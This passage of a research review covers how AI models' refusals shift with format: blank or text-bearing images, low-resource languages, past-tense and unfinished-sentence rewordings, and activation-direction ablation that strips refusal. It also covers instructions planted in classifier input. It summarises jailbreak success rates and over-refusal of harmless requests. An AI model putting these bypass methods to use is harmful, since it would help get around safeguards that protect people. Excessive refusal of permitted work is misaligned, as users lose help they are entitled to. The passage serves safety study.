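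The researchers then compared images with each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 more requests in 100 with a black rectangle than with a white one of the same size, and it refused no request with only the white one. With an image of a typed caption about a mountain landscape, Gemini refused 30 more requests than with a blank image of the same size, and Claude refused 28 more, but GPT-4o mini refused just one more. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, refused 16 more requests in 100 with the largest blank image (1,536 pixels on each side) than with the smallest (256 pixels).

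The models' behaviour could be defended if people attach images more often to risky requests, because an attachment would then be a reasonable warning sign. The study has no data on real use to test this. But a model that treated attachments only as a warning sign should react equally to a black rectangle and a white one. The models didn't, so this can't be the whole explanation, though it may play some part.

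Telling the models that the image was a placeholder unrelated to the request reduced refusals only a little in three of them, from 64% to 52% for Claude, from 43% to 36% for GPT-4o mini and from 34% to 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the blank image had hardly affected, the instruction raised refusals from 14% to 47%.

In a follow-up without any images, the instruction alone made Gemini 2.5 Flash more cautious. The model refused 14% of borderline requests with no instruction, 24% when told to respond to the text of the request, and 40% when also told that any attached file was a placeholder. Replacing "file" with "image" made no real difference.

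An image also makes the input longer, because the model converts it into units called tokens, as it does with text. To test the effect of length, the researchers added neutral filler sentences that took up about as many tokens as blank images of three sizes. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the borderline requests with nothing added. The table shows how it responded to each kind of addition.

| Added tokens, approximately | Refused with filler text | Refused with a blank image |
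|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47% | 73% |
| 260 | 50% | 76% |
| 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

The filler never raised refusals above the original level, so added length alone does not explain the image's effect on this model.

A company that hosts a model could also add its own filter for requests with images. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested this by running identical copies of Google's open model Gemma 3 12B on a commercial service and on their own server. Adding the image raised refusals from 6% to 13% on the service and from 5% to 12% on their server. The similar increases are evidence against a hosting effect for Gemma, but the image had only a small effect on that model, and commercial filters could still contribute to the much larger increases for Claude or GPT-4o mini. Qwen3-VL-8B provides stronger evidence that an image can raise refusals without a commercial filter. On the researchers' own server,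 the blank image raised its refusals by 32, 28 and 29 percentage points in three separate tests.

### Open models with no effect or the opposite effect

Three other open models showed no significant rise in refusals of borderline requests. With the blank image, refusals went from 38% to 37% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 48% to 55% for InternVL3-8B and from 4% to 2% for Pixtral 12B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B belong to the same family, so a model's developer is not enough to predict whether an image will affect it.

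The blank image also made Pixtral much less safe, raising the success rate for harmful requests from 48% to 81%. The answers to 37 requests became harmful, and the answers to four stopped being harmful. Some of Pixtral's answers opened with legal and ethical warnings when the request was only text, but lost them when the image was attached. For LLaVA-1.5, the rate rose from 37% to 76%, with 39 answers becoming harmful and none changing in the other direction.

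An earlier paper, *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025), also reported this loss of safety. Even blank images raised attack success and moved models' internal activity in a direction associated with safe requests. The effect also varies between models when the text is plainly harmful. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a blank image raised refusals from 85.6% to 95.6% for Qwen3-VL-2B, lowered them from 90.7% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and barely changed them for most of the other eight models.

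The effect can also depend on the format of the text that accompanies the image. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2% of OR-Bench's harmful requests, so a blank image could hardly lower the rate further. Zhang, Feng and colleagues therefore used other harmful requests that succeeded more often, and also presented them in three encoded formats. Adding the image lowered the success rate from 17% to 7% for plain requests and from 52% to 40% for requests written in set theory notation. For requests written as computer code, the rate rose from 63% to 73%, though the rise was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.052). Testing plain text with an image would therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds to encoded text with the same image.

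### Describing written instructions

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) studied refusals when an image contains harmful text but the user doesn't ask the model to act on it. They rendered 1,200 harmful instructions and 1,200 similar harmless ones as images and gave 18 models the same typed request each time: "Describe the image." They treated refusals as excessive because describing an image is harmless even if its text is not. In their view, the best response describes the image and warns about the harmful text without repeating its details.

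The table shows refusal rates for a selection of the models.

| Model | Harmless text in image | Harmful text in image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.1% | 2.8% |

Almost every model described the harmless images, so the refusals of harmful ones depended on what the words in them meant. GPT-4.1's safety behaviour extended to words in images, but too broadly. Ren and colleagues found cases where it tried to follow the instruction in an image instead of describing the image. A model that does this might refuse because it mistakes the written instruction for the user's request.

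The refusal rates also seem to include some of the responses the researchers considered best. Their human baseline scores 100% both for refusing and for describing the image safely with a warning, which is possible only if the two categories overlap. GPT-5 Nano gave safe descriptions with a warning in 12.9% of its responses, so these may account for most of its 14.5% refusal rate. GPT-4.1 gave them in only 0.2% of its responses, so nearly all the responses counted as refusals were outright refusals.

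Changing the image's appearance also affected some models, even though the words and task stayed the same and the researchers chose changes that kept the text readable. Adding a noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate for harmful text from about 70% to 82%. Gemini and GPT-5 models usually varied by less than five points. Translating the text into Chinese had a larger effect on some models, lowering GPT-5 Nano's rate of direct answers from 86% to 62%.

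*DUAL-Bench* did not include a text-only version of the same task, such as asking a model to describe a typed harmful instruction, so it can't show whether GPT-4.1 was more cautious about words in images than about words in text.

### Why images can lower safety and raise refusals

The studies seem to disagree partly because they count different things. Jailbreak tests count harmful answers, while *DUAL-Bench* counts refusals of a harmless task. The blank-image study counted both and found that a single shift in threshold could both reduce harmful answers and increase unnecessary refusals.

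Where the harmful content appears also matters. Attaching a blank image does not hide harmful content that stays in the text. When the content is moved into an image, the model may fail to recognise it as harmful even though it can read it well enough to answer. Both effects can occur in the same model.

Suppose a model gives each request a risk score and refuses anything above 50. A question about bread scores 5, a harmless question about poisonous plants scores 40, and a harmful request scores 80. If attaching an image adds 15 points, the plant question rises to 55 and the model refuses it, while still answering the bread question and refusing the harmful request. Now suppose that moving the harmful request into the image takes 50 points off its score, because the model recognises harm less well in pictures. The score is then 80 + 15 − 50 = 45, and the model answers. The same model could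 therefore refuse more harmless text requests when an image is attached and still answer harmful requests placed in the image. None of these studies measured such scores, and for models like Pixtral the image would have to lower the score.

Both outcomes show that refusal depends on format, but they are different failures. A model that refuses harmful text but answers the same words in a picture has failed to carry its refusals over to the new format. If adding a blank rectangle makes a model refuse a harmless question about plants, it still refuses in the new format but is less able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The four small models that Zhang and colleagues tested with look-alike letters showed a similar loss of this ability.

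The distinction also affects how researchers should compare text with images. In the example, bare text scores 80 and the typographic image scores 45, but this 35-point difference understates the effect of moving the words into the image. With a blank image attached, the text version would score 95, showing the full 50-point loss. Broomfield and colleagues compared plain text with images without this control, so they could have underestimated the safety lost by moving the words in a model that becomes more cautious with any image.

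## Evidence from inside the models

When a model answers a harmful request written in a new format, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases, so counting refusals doesn't show which happened.

The two failures call for different remedies. If a model doesn't recognise harm in Tamil, its developers have to train it to, probably with examples of harmful and harmless Tamil requests. If it recognises the harm but still rarely refuses, more training in recognising harm may achieve little. The developers would need to make recognition lead to refusal more reliably, or build an alarm triggered directly by the model's recognition of harm. Excessive refusals may also have either cause. When Llama 3.1 refused nearly every request in look-alike letters, it may have misjudged the harmless ones or refused them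 despite judging them correctly.

### Finding a direction and removing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. Each list marks a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to properties such as harmfulness.

The simplest method is a difference of means. Researchers run the model on harmful and harmless requests and average the activations for each set. If *μ* is the harmful average and *ν* the harmless one, the direction is *r* = *μ* − *ν*. Dividing *r* by its length gives *r̂*, which has a length of 1. For a new request with activations *x*, the product *r̂*·*x* measures how far the request lies along this direction. Ablation removes that part of the activations and leaves the rest alone:

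*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂*·*x*)*r̂*.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then *r* = (3, 4), its length is 5, and *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). A request at (5, 5) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation moves it to (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6), where its score is zero. Researchers can also add *r* to the activations of a harmless request.

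A direction that separates two sets of requests is only evidence of a correlation, since the sets may differ in topic or vocabulary and the model may not use the direction. Ablating or adding the direction tests whether it affects what the model does.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied both tests to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers calculated each model's direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, using the activations just after the user's text. Ablating the direction at every layer made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests; one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

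The ablation barely changed most scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests, so it did not work by damaging the models broadly. But it didn't always eliminate refusal. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests with no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), but to only 22.6% with its usual system prompt, which includes safety rules.

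Later research has also found more than one direction linked to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals and found that they had distinct directions, although pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal.

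Arditi and colleagues did not claim to know what their direction represents, which matters more for the question of formats. It could represent refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name. In one small model, they found that adding an adversarial string to harmful requests suppressed the direction, while random strings of the same length did not. Because the direction could represent either harm or refusal, its suppression doesn't show which of the two the string affected.

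### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's encoding of harmfulness from its encoding of refusal by comparing two points in the input. One is the last token of the user's request, and the other comes a few tokens later, at the end of the markers that chat software inserts before the model's reply. Both points carry information about the whole request, but removing the markers lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 8B, and by 15 to 17 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B.

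The most informative requests were those that the models handled wrongly. At the first point, the activations for harmful requests that a model answered mostly resembled those for harmful requests it refused, and the activations for harmless requests it refused resembled those for other harmless requests. At the second point, activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculated a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

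Pushing a harmless request along either direction could cause a refusal, so refusals alone would not show that the directions differ. The researchers instead asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, a push towards harmfulness should change the answer to "Certainly", whereas a push towards refusal should favour "No". Qwen2 followed this pattern, and other models gave similar results. This is stronger evidence than the grouping of activations, because changing the harmfulness signal changed the model's stated judgement.

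They then examined successful jailbreaks. The table shows the share whose harmfulness signal was still on the harmful side of the dividing line.

| Model | Adversarial string | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75% | 54% |

Both kinds of failure therefore occur. Adversarial strings nearly always left the harmfulness signal in place, so in most of these cases the model recognized the harm but did not refuse. Persuasion often moved the signal to the harmless side, perhaps because it changes the purpose given for the request. Where to draw the line between harmful and harmless is partly a matter of choice, so the percentages are approximate. None of these jailbreaks changes only the format, as translation does, so the results show what can happen but don't establish what happens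 when a request is in another language or in an image.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. Training can therefore change whether a model refuses without much changing how it recognizes harm, and safety training plausibly does the same sometimes.

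### Refusal directions in 14 languages

Translation allows a closer test of whether safety training carries over between formats. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. They call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. In models from four families, ablating the refusal direction calculated from English made the models comply with more harmful requests in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai also worked. In three models, ablating any one of these raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other safety-aligned languages.

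Refusal in German or Thai thus seems to depend on much the same direction as in English, even though the models refuse at different rates across these languages. The researchers suggest that the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score. For each request, let *a* be its average distance from others of its own kind and *b* its average distance from the other kind. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, averaged over all requests, so 1 means clear separation and 0 means overlap. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests answered, then the silhouette score.

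| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9%, 0.50 | 9.6%, 0.39 | 0.4%, 0.31 |
| German | 3.5%, 0.22 | 13.5%, 0.24 | 1.4%, 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0%, 0.24 | 21.0%, 0.21 | 4.5%, 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9%, 0.23 | 14.9%, 0.20 | 3.1%, 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9%, 0.32 | 74.0%, 0.29 | 56.6%, 0.23 |

All three models separate harmful from harmless requests best in English and answer the fewest harmful ones in English, but the separation scores do not explain the differences between the other languages well. Llama separated requests less clearly in German than in Yoruba, yet it answered 3.5% of the harmful ones in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to harmful requests that lie close to each other but not far from the harmless ones.

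They also took these measurements at the layer where the refusal direction was most effective, which they describe as downstream of recognising harm. Poor separation there could mean that the model never recognised the harm, or that it recognised it earlier but passed on only a weak signal.

### Languages the model rarely refuses in

Yoruba was the only language in that study for which models clearly had little training data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before and after ablating the refusal direction extracted from each language.

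| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English and Belarusian directions transferred well. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, and removing it made the model refuse more often in Bashkir. Because the model already answered most Bashkir and Tajik requests, Ivanova measured each increase in the answer rate as a share of the largest possible increase, (*c*₁ − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀), where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the rates before and after ablation. From this measure, Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably control refusal in any language.

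The Tajik direction is weaker and less consistent than the English one, but it isn't useless. Removing it raised the rate in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the possible increase. Scores based on the possible increase are unstable when the starting rate is already close to 100%. In Bashkir, for example, a fall of 16 points becomes a score of −1.30.

Adding the English direction reduced the share of unrefused requests to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Silhouette scores followed a similar order: 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. This fits the idea that the model recognises harm less well in Tajik and Bashkir. But it may also understand these languages less well in general, and the study counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, including any that are confused or useless. Ivanova checked the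 translations using knowledge of related languages and considered the check weakest for Bashkir.

Comparing languages at only one layer could also miss a signal that forms in later layers. The Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, where the study measured refusal, but resembled it more around layers 35 to 40.

### Recognising harm in one layer and refusing in another

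In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) followed the process through the layers of Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

The model's middle layers represented harm in much the same way in every language. At layer 11 of 19, the cosine similarity between harm directions was about 0.95 for pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The language itself also became harder to identify from the activations. A simple classifier identified it correctly 99.6% of the time at layer 1, but only 40% of the time at layer 11.

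The refusal direction, which the researchers calculated separately by comparing refusals with compliant answers, was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. The difference between refusing and complying was small in the early layers and about 37 times as large at layer 18 as at layer 4. To test whether recognising harm could still cause refusal, they added the harm direction at layer 10 for each new token the model wrote. This turned 65% of its answers to harmful requests into refusals (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%) and made it refuse 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size changed only about 13% of the answers to harmful requests. When they added the harm direction in a single pass, its effect faded within about two layers, which suggests that the refusal builds up as the model writes.

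Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages "is not a failure to detect harm". The same diagnosis appears in the title of *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. But the harm signal was weaker in the Indian languages, where the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations was 22 to 25, compared with 37.4 in English. Strengthening the signal produced refusals, so part of the problem may be that the model recognises harm in those languages too weakly to refuse.

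Another cause may be in the later layers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which in most layers sends each token through a few of 128 parallel components called experts. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. At layer 18, at most two were. The model may therefore represent harm similarly across languages but use different experts to act on it. This pattern also appeared in a second open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. That model did not write out its reasoning in the test, so the test could not confirm that refusal builds up during writing.

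These findings can fit with the weaker separation that Wang and colleagues found outside English. They measured activations where refusal forms, whereas the harm directions in Sarvam-30B were most alike earlier. A model could recognize harm in a similar way across languages, then lose some of that similarity before it forms a refusal. However, the two studies used different models, and neither applied both kinds of measurement to the same requests.

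### Text and pictures in ten models

The evidence for shared recognition is weaker with images. Li and colleagues studied ten open vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They combined 472 harmful topics with three kinds of typed text and eight image conditions, for about 11,300 tests per model. The typed text was a harmful request, an unrelated harmless one, or a neutral instruction to describe how to do what the picture showed. The images included blank rectangles, harmless photographs, harmful pictures and written harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models.

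| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful picture | Harmless text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful words in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91% | 77% | 19% | 62% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 86% | 96% | 42% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97% | 98% | 25% | 89% | 95% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92% | 92% | 6% | 58% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 100% | 17% | 89% | 100% |
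| GLM-4.1V-9B | 79% | 68% | 4% | 10% | 62% |

When the typed request was harmful, the picture usually made little difference, and five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time in every image condition. The main exceptions were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which refused less often with a harmful picture, and Qwen3-VL-2B, which refused more often with any image. Some commercial models similarly refused more often with a blank image. When the typed request was harmless, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time even when the picture was harmful.

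Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text. How they chose topics favours that result, because they kept only topics that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. A low refusal rate for harmless questions paired with harmful pictures is also often correct, since the answer need not involve the picture.

The neutral instruction is more revealing because the harm comes from the image. When the image was a harmful picture, four models refused about 89% or more of these requests, so some models respond to visual harm. Yet all ten refused more often when the image contained harmful words. Li and colleagues suggest that a model reads the words and then applies the safety behaviour it learned from text. Another possible reason is that the harmful aim is more precise in a written request than in a picture.

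### Looking for the neurons behind refusal

To find out which parts of the models produced these refusals, Li and colleagues searched for individual neurons. In this study, a neuron is a single number in one component of a layer, and each model has about a million of them. The search had three steps:

1. They compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered, and kept the roughly 2,000 neurons that differed most.
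2. They replaced the value of each leading candidate with its average on safe requests. If this made a refusal less likely than the same change to randomly chosen control neurons did, they kept the candidate.
3. They switched off the neurons they had found and searched twice more, because other neurons can take over when the main ones stop working.

For text, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, averaging 88, or less than 0.01% of the total. Ablating them reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same datasets, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different dataset. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. The first round of the search found as few as 38% of a model's final set, and later rounds found the rest.

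Some of these neurons may control the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. In Qwen3.5-9B, ablation reduced the use of stock refusal phrases by 30.5 points on the different dataset, but an AI judge that read the full answers found only 7.5 points fewer refusals. In other models the two figures were much closer.

The same search with harmful pictures and a neutral instruction found only 0 to 9 neurons per model. Their effects were often large on pictures from the original dataset but mostly disappeared on other pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating the only neuron found reduced refusals by 40 points on the original kind of picture but did not change them on a second set. These neurons may respond to features of the dataset, since more than four fifths of its harmful pictures came from one source. The search found no visual neurons in GLM-4.1V-9B, but that model refused only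 about 6% of the pictures, so there was little refusal behavior to trace. It also found none in Gemma-4-31B, although that model refused most of the pictures.

The text neurons also contributed to the refusal of harmful pictures. Ablating them reduced refusals by an average of 43 percentage points when the typed request was harmful and 20 points when only the picture was. Ablating the visual neurons had almost no effect on refusals of harmful typed requests and no consistent effect on refusals of harmful pictures. The two formats therefore share part of their refusal mechanism. But without the text neurons, the models still refused about 46% of the harmful pictures on average, down from about 65%, so other parts of the network must have been able to produce many of those refusals.

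A search that tests one neuron at a time can miss a mechanism that spreads a small effect over many neurons, so a model could have extensive visual safety behaviour and almost no neurons that pass the test. Li and colleagues also changed only the language part of each model and did not examine the components that process the image first.

### How many directions?

Li and colleagues looked for a more distributed mechanism. They found the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs, then ablated increasing numbers of them at one layer. They conclude that about five directions capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell, compared with ablating the same number of random directions.

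| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Visual | Visual, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

The effect on text nearly stops growing after five directions, while the effect on pictures keeps growing up to 50. In three other models with enough refusals to measure, going from 5 to 50 visual directions added 9 to 35 points.

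The comparison with random directions makes the result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B less clear. Removing one visual direction lowered refusals by 25 points more than removing a random one, and removing 50 lowered them by 28 points more than removing 50 random ones. Most of the effect beyond chance therefore came from the first direction, and much of the further drop in refusals may have come from disrupting the model in general. The study reports no random comparison for the other three models, whose results look more favourable to its conclusion.

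Ablating the five text directions also reduced refusal by only five points, so they cannot contain everything that makes the model refuse. Arditi and colleagues got a much larger effect with one direction, but they ablated it at every layer. A model that loses a signal at only one layer may be able to rebuild it later. The neuron results are better evidence of a difference between text and images than the counts of 5 and 50. Even that difference may not be specific to safety, because visual information in general could be more spread out than information from text.

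### Restoring the meaning without restoring refusal

A model's response can also depend more on how a message makes a claim than on the claim itself. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, studied this in image generators. They asked for pictures of signs that stated harmful claims, then for signs that posed the same claims as questions and affirmed them separately, since a question alone doesn't endorse a claim. OpenAI's gpt-image-2 returned a picture for 16.3% of 300 direct requests and 43.3% of the altered ones, and an AI judge found that nearly all the pictures endorsed the original claim.

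The difference is partly due to selection, because all 300 requests had already failed once in their direct version. On two random samples of 100 requests, the rate rose from 78% to 91% and from 6% to 11%. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the model refused a failed request or a separate guardrail blocked it.

Xu and colleagues therefore looked for a similar effect in the text responses of an open model, Qwen3.5-VL-27B. It refused 29.6% of 108 direct statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions with an affirmation. In 105 further examples, they measured activations along a refusal direction. Phrasing a claim as a question lowered these activations, and adding an affirmation reversed only 63% of the drop, even though it restored the claim's meaning.

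In 13 cases where the model refused the statement but not the affirmed question, they then replaced part of the activations for the question with those for the statement. The model now refused 12 of the 13, so the remaining internal difference affected its behaviour. Applying an average of these differences also restored refusal in 11 of 15 new cases, but caused 2 new refusals among 26 harmless ones. This is direct evidence that a model can express the restored meaning in its answer without returning to its earlier refusal, but only for a few selected cases in one text model. They did not examine the internals of the image generators, which may fail for a different reason.

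## Evidence from training on some formats and testing on others

Testing a finished model cannot show whether its refusal in Welsh carried over from English or came from training in Welsh. To find out, researchers can train a model themselves on one format and test it on another that they left out of training, called the held-out format.

Suppose researchers make three copies of a model. They train the first to refuse harmful requests in English and the second to refuse the same requests in Welsh. The third, the control, gets the same amount of extra training on ordinary conversations. They then send each copy 100 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones, all in Welsh, and count a harmful request as refused if it gets no answer.

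| Extra training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 60 | 5 | 35 points |
| Refusals in English | 40 | 20 | 40 points |
| Refusals in Welsh | 10 | 8 | 82 points |

Most of the apparent transfer from English to Welsh came from refusing more requests of every kind. Welsh training prevented 50 harmful answers and English training prevented 20, an apparent transfer of 40%. But the copy trained in English also refused 15 more harmless requests than the control, so its harm gap (the difference between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests) was only five points larger than the control's.

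The control is needed because any extra training can change how often a model refuses. The copy trained in Welsh shows how much improvement was possible, which might be very little if the model reads Welsh badly. Testing on new requests prevents a model from doing well just by recognising topics from its training. Some uncertainty remains because researchers usually start with a model that its developer has already trained to refuse, perhaps in Welsh as well.

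### Past-tense questions

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that rewording harmful requests in the past tense often got around refusals, then tried to fix this with training. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of direct requests, but to 88% when they tried up to 20 past-tense rewordings of each. The rate was already 57% with a single rewording, so the extra attempts explain only part of the increase. When a second AI model judged the answers, the rate after 20 attempts was 65%.

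They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. To limit over-refusal, they mixed in ordinary conversations. They kept the number of refusals fixed and lowered the share of refusals by adding more ordinary conversations.

| Refusals as a share of training data | Ordinary conversations, approximately | Harmless requests refused | Past-tense attacks that succeeded |
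|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 3% | 74% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 6% | 24% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 22% | 0% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 32% | 2% |
| 30% | 900 | 61% | 0% |

A few hundred training examples were enough to close the gap, but the share of refusals among them affected how often the model refused harmless requests. With refusals at 5% of the data, no past-tense attack succeeded, and the model refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. At 30%, it was no safer and refused 61%. Training with 2% refusals was a compromise, and the resulting model compared well with Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests and failed on 27% of the past-tense attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the balance further.

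Two of the judges' rates for the untrained model are odd-numbered percentages, which 50 requests cannot produce, so its figures seem to cover all 100 requests rather than just the 50 in the test. That mismatch is much too small to explain a fall from 74% to zero.

This experiment held out requests, not a format, so it shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo could learn to refuse new harmful questions in the past tense, but not whether the same training would have helped it refuse them in the future tense or in Welsh. The over-refusal test used JailbreakBench's harmless requests, and the researchers mention no past-tense versions of them. A model that had learned to refuse most questions about history could therefore have done well on it. To rule this out, the test would need harmless past-tense questions such as "How did people bake bread without yeast?"

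OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason about its usage policies before answering, but they were still much more vulnerable to past-tense requests than to direct ones. With 20 attempts, the past tense succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, compared with 3% and 2% for direct requests. The second judge put both past-tense rates at 50%, and some of the answers counted as successes gave only general information. OpenAI's input filters blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. More recent frontier models may do better, since *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* found that rewording had a small effect on average.

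### Unfinished sentences

A prompt that stops mid-sentence can get a harmful answer because the model tends to finish the sentence before it refuses. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, sorted such prompts into nine kinds by what the unfinished part introduces, such as a method, a list or an example. They trained a small Llama 3 model to refuse three of the kinds immediately, then tested it on all nine.

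After training, most of the six held-out kinds of prompt became more likely to draw a harmful answer, and the model took longer to refuse. Results improved only on prompts that introduced a numbered structure. But Kim and colleagues describe most of these changes as marginal, so the evidence that training made the model less safe is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help.

Even that result is not a clear failure of transfer, because the training barely worked on two of the three kinds of prompt it included. The model improved clearly only on prompts that introduced a method. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned to react to distinctive phrases but could not do the same with phrases that are also common in harmless text.

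The model also improved more on complete questions than on unfinished ones, although its training used unfinished ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between refusing immediately and continuing the sentence coherently, as pretraining taught it to do. Complete questions do not create this conflict. The model may therefore have learned something about refusing harmful requests that it could use only when a refusal fitted the text.

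The same kind of training made Qwen3-4B's refusals start sooner, but it also made attacks succeed more often and made the model's writing worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the explicit refusals that the training forced and Qwen's usual style, which is to reinterpret a harmful request safely.

### Instructions planted in a text

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) used a design much closer to the ideal, but for a different task. Its model, Laya, reads a text and chooses one of several fixed options, such as whether a customer's message is a complaint or a compliment. An attacker can hide a sentence in the text that tells Laya which option to choose. Laya writes no text, so it cannot refuse. The correct response is to ignore the hidden sentence and choose the right option.

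They trained each copy of Laya on 2,818 ordinary examples and 761 extra ones. For the control, the extra examples repeated ordinary ones unchanged. For each of the other copies, the extra examples contained one kind of attack or a mixture of four. The tests used new kinds of planted sentence and new Unicode variants, which change or add characters without planting an instruction. A planted-sentence attack succeeded if Laya chose the attacker's option, and a Unicode attack succeeded if it changed Laya's answer from right to wrong.

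The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training reduced the success rate by, relative to the control. The control's success rate was about 34% for held-out sentences and 35% for Unicode variants.

| Extra examples contained | Held-out sentences | Unicode variants |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to choose an option | 30.0 | 2.2 |
| The name of the wrong option, given as a label | 29.1 | 1.0 |
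| Altered characters | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Irrelevant text | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| All four | 30.0 | 3.0 |

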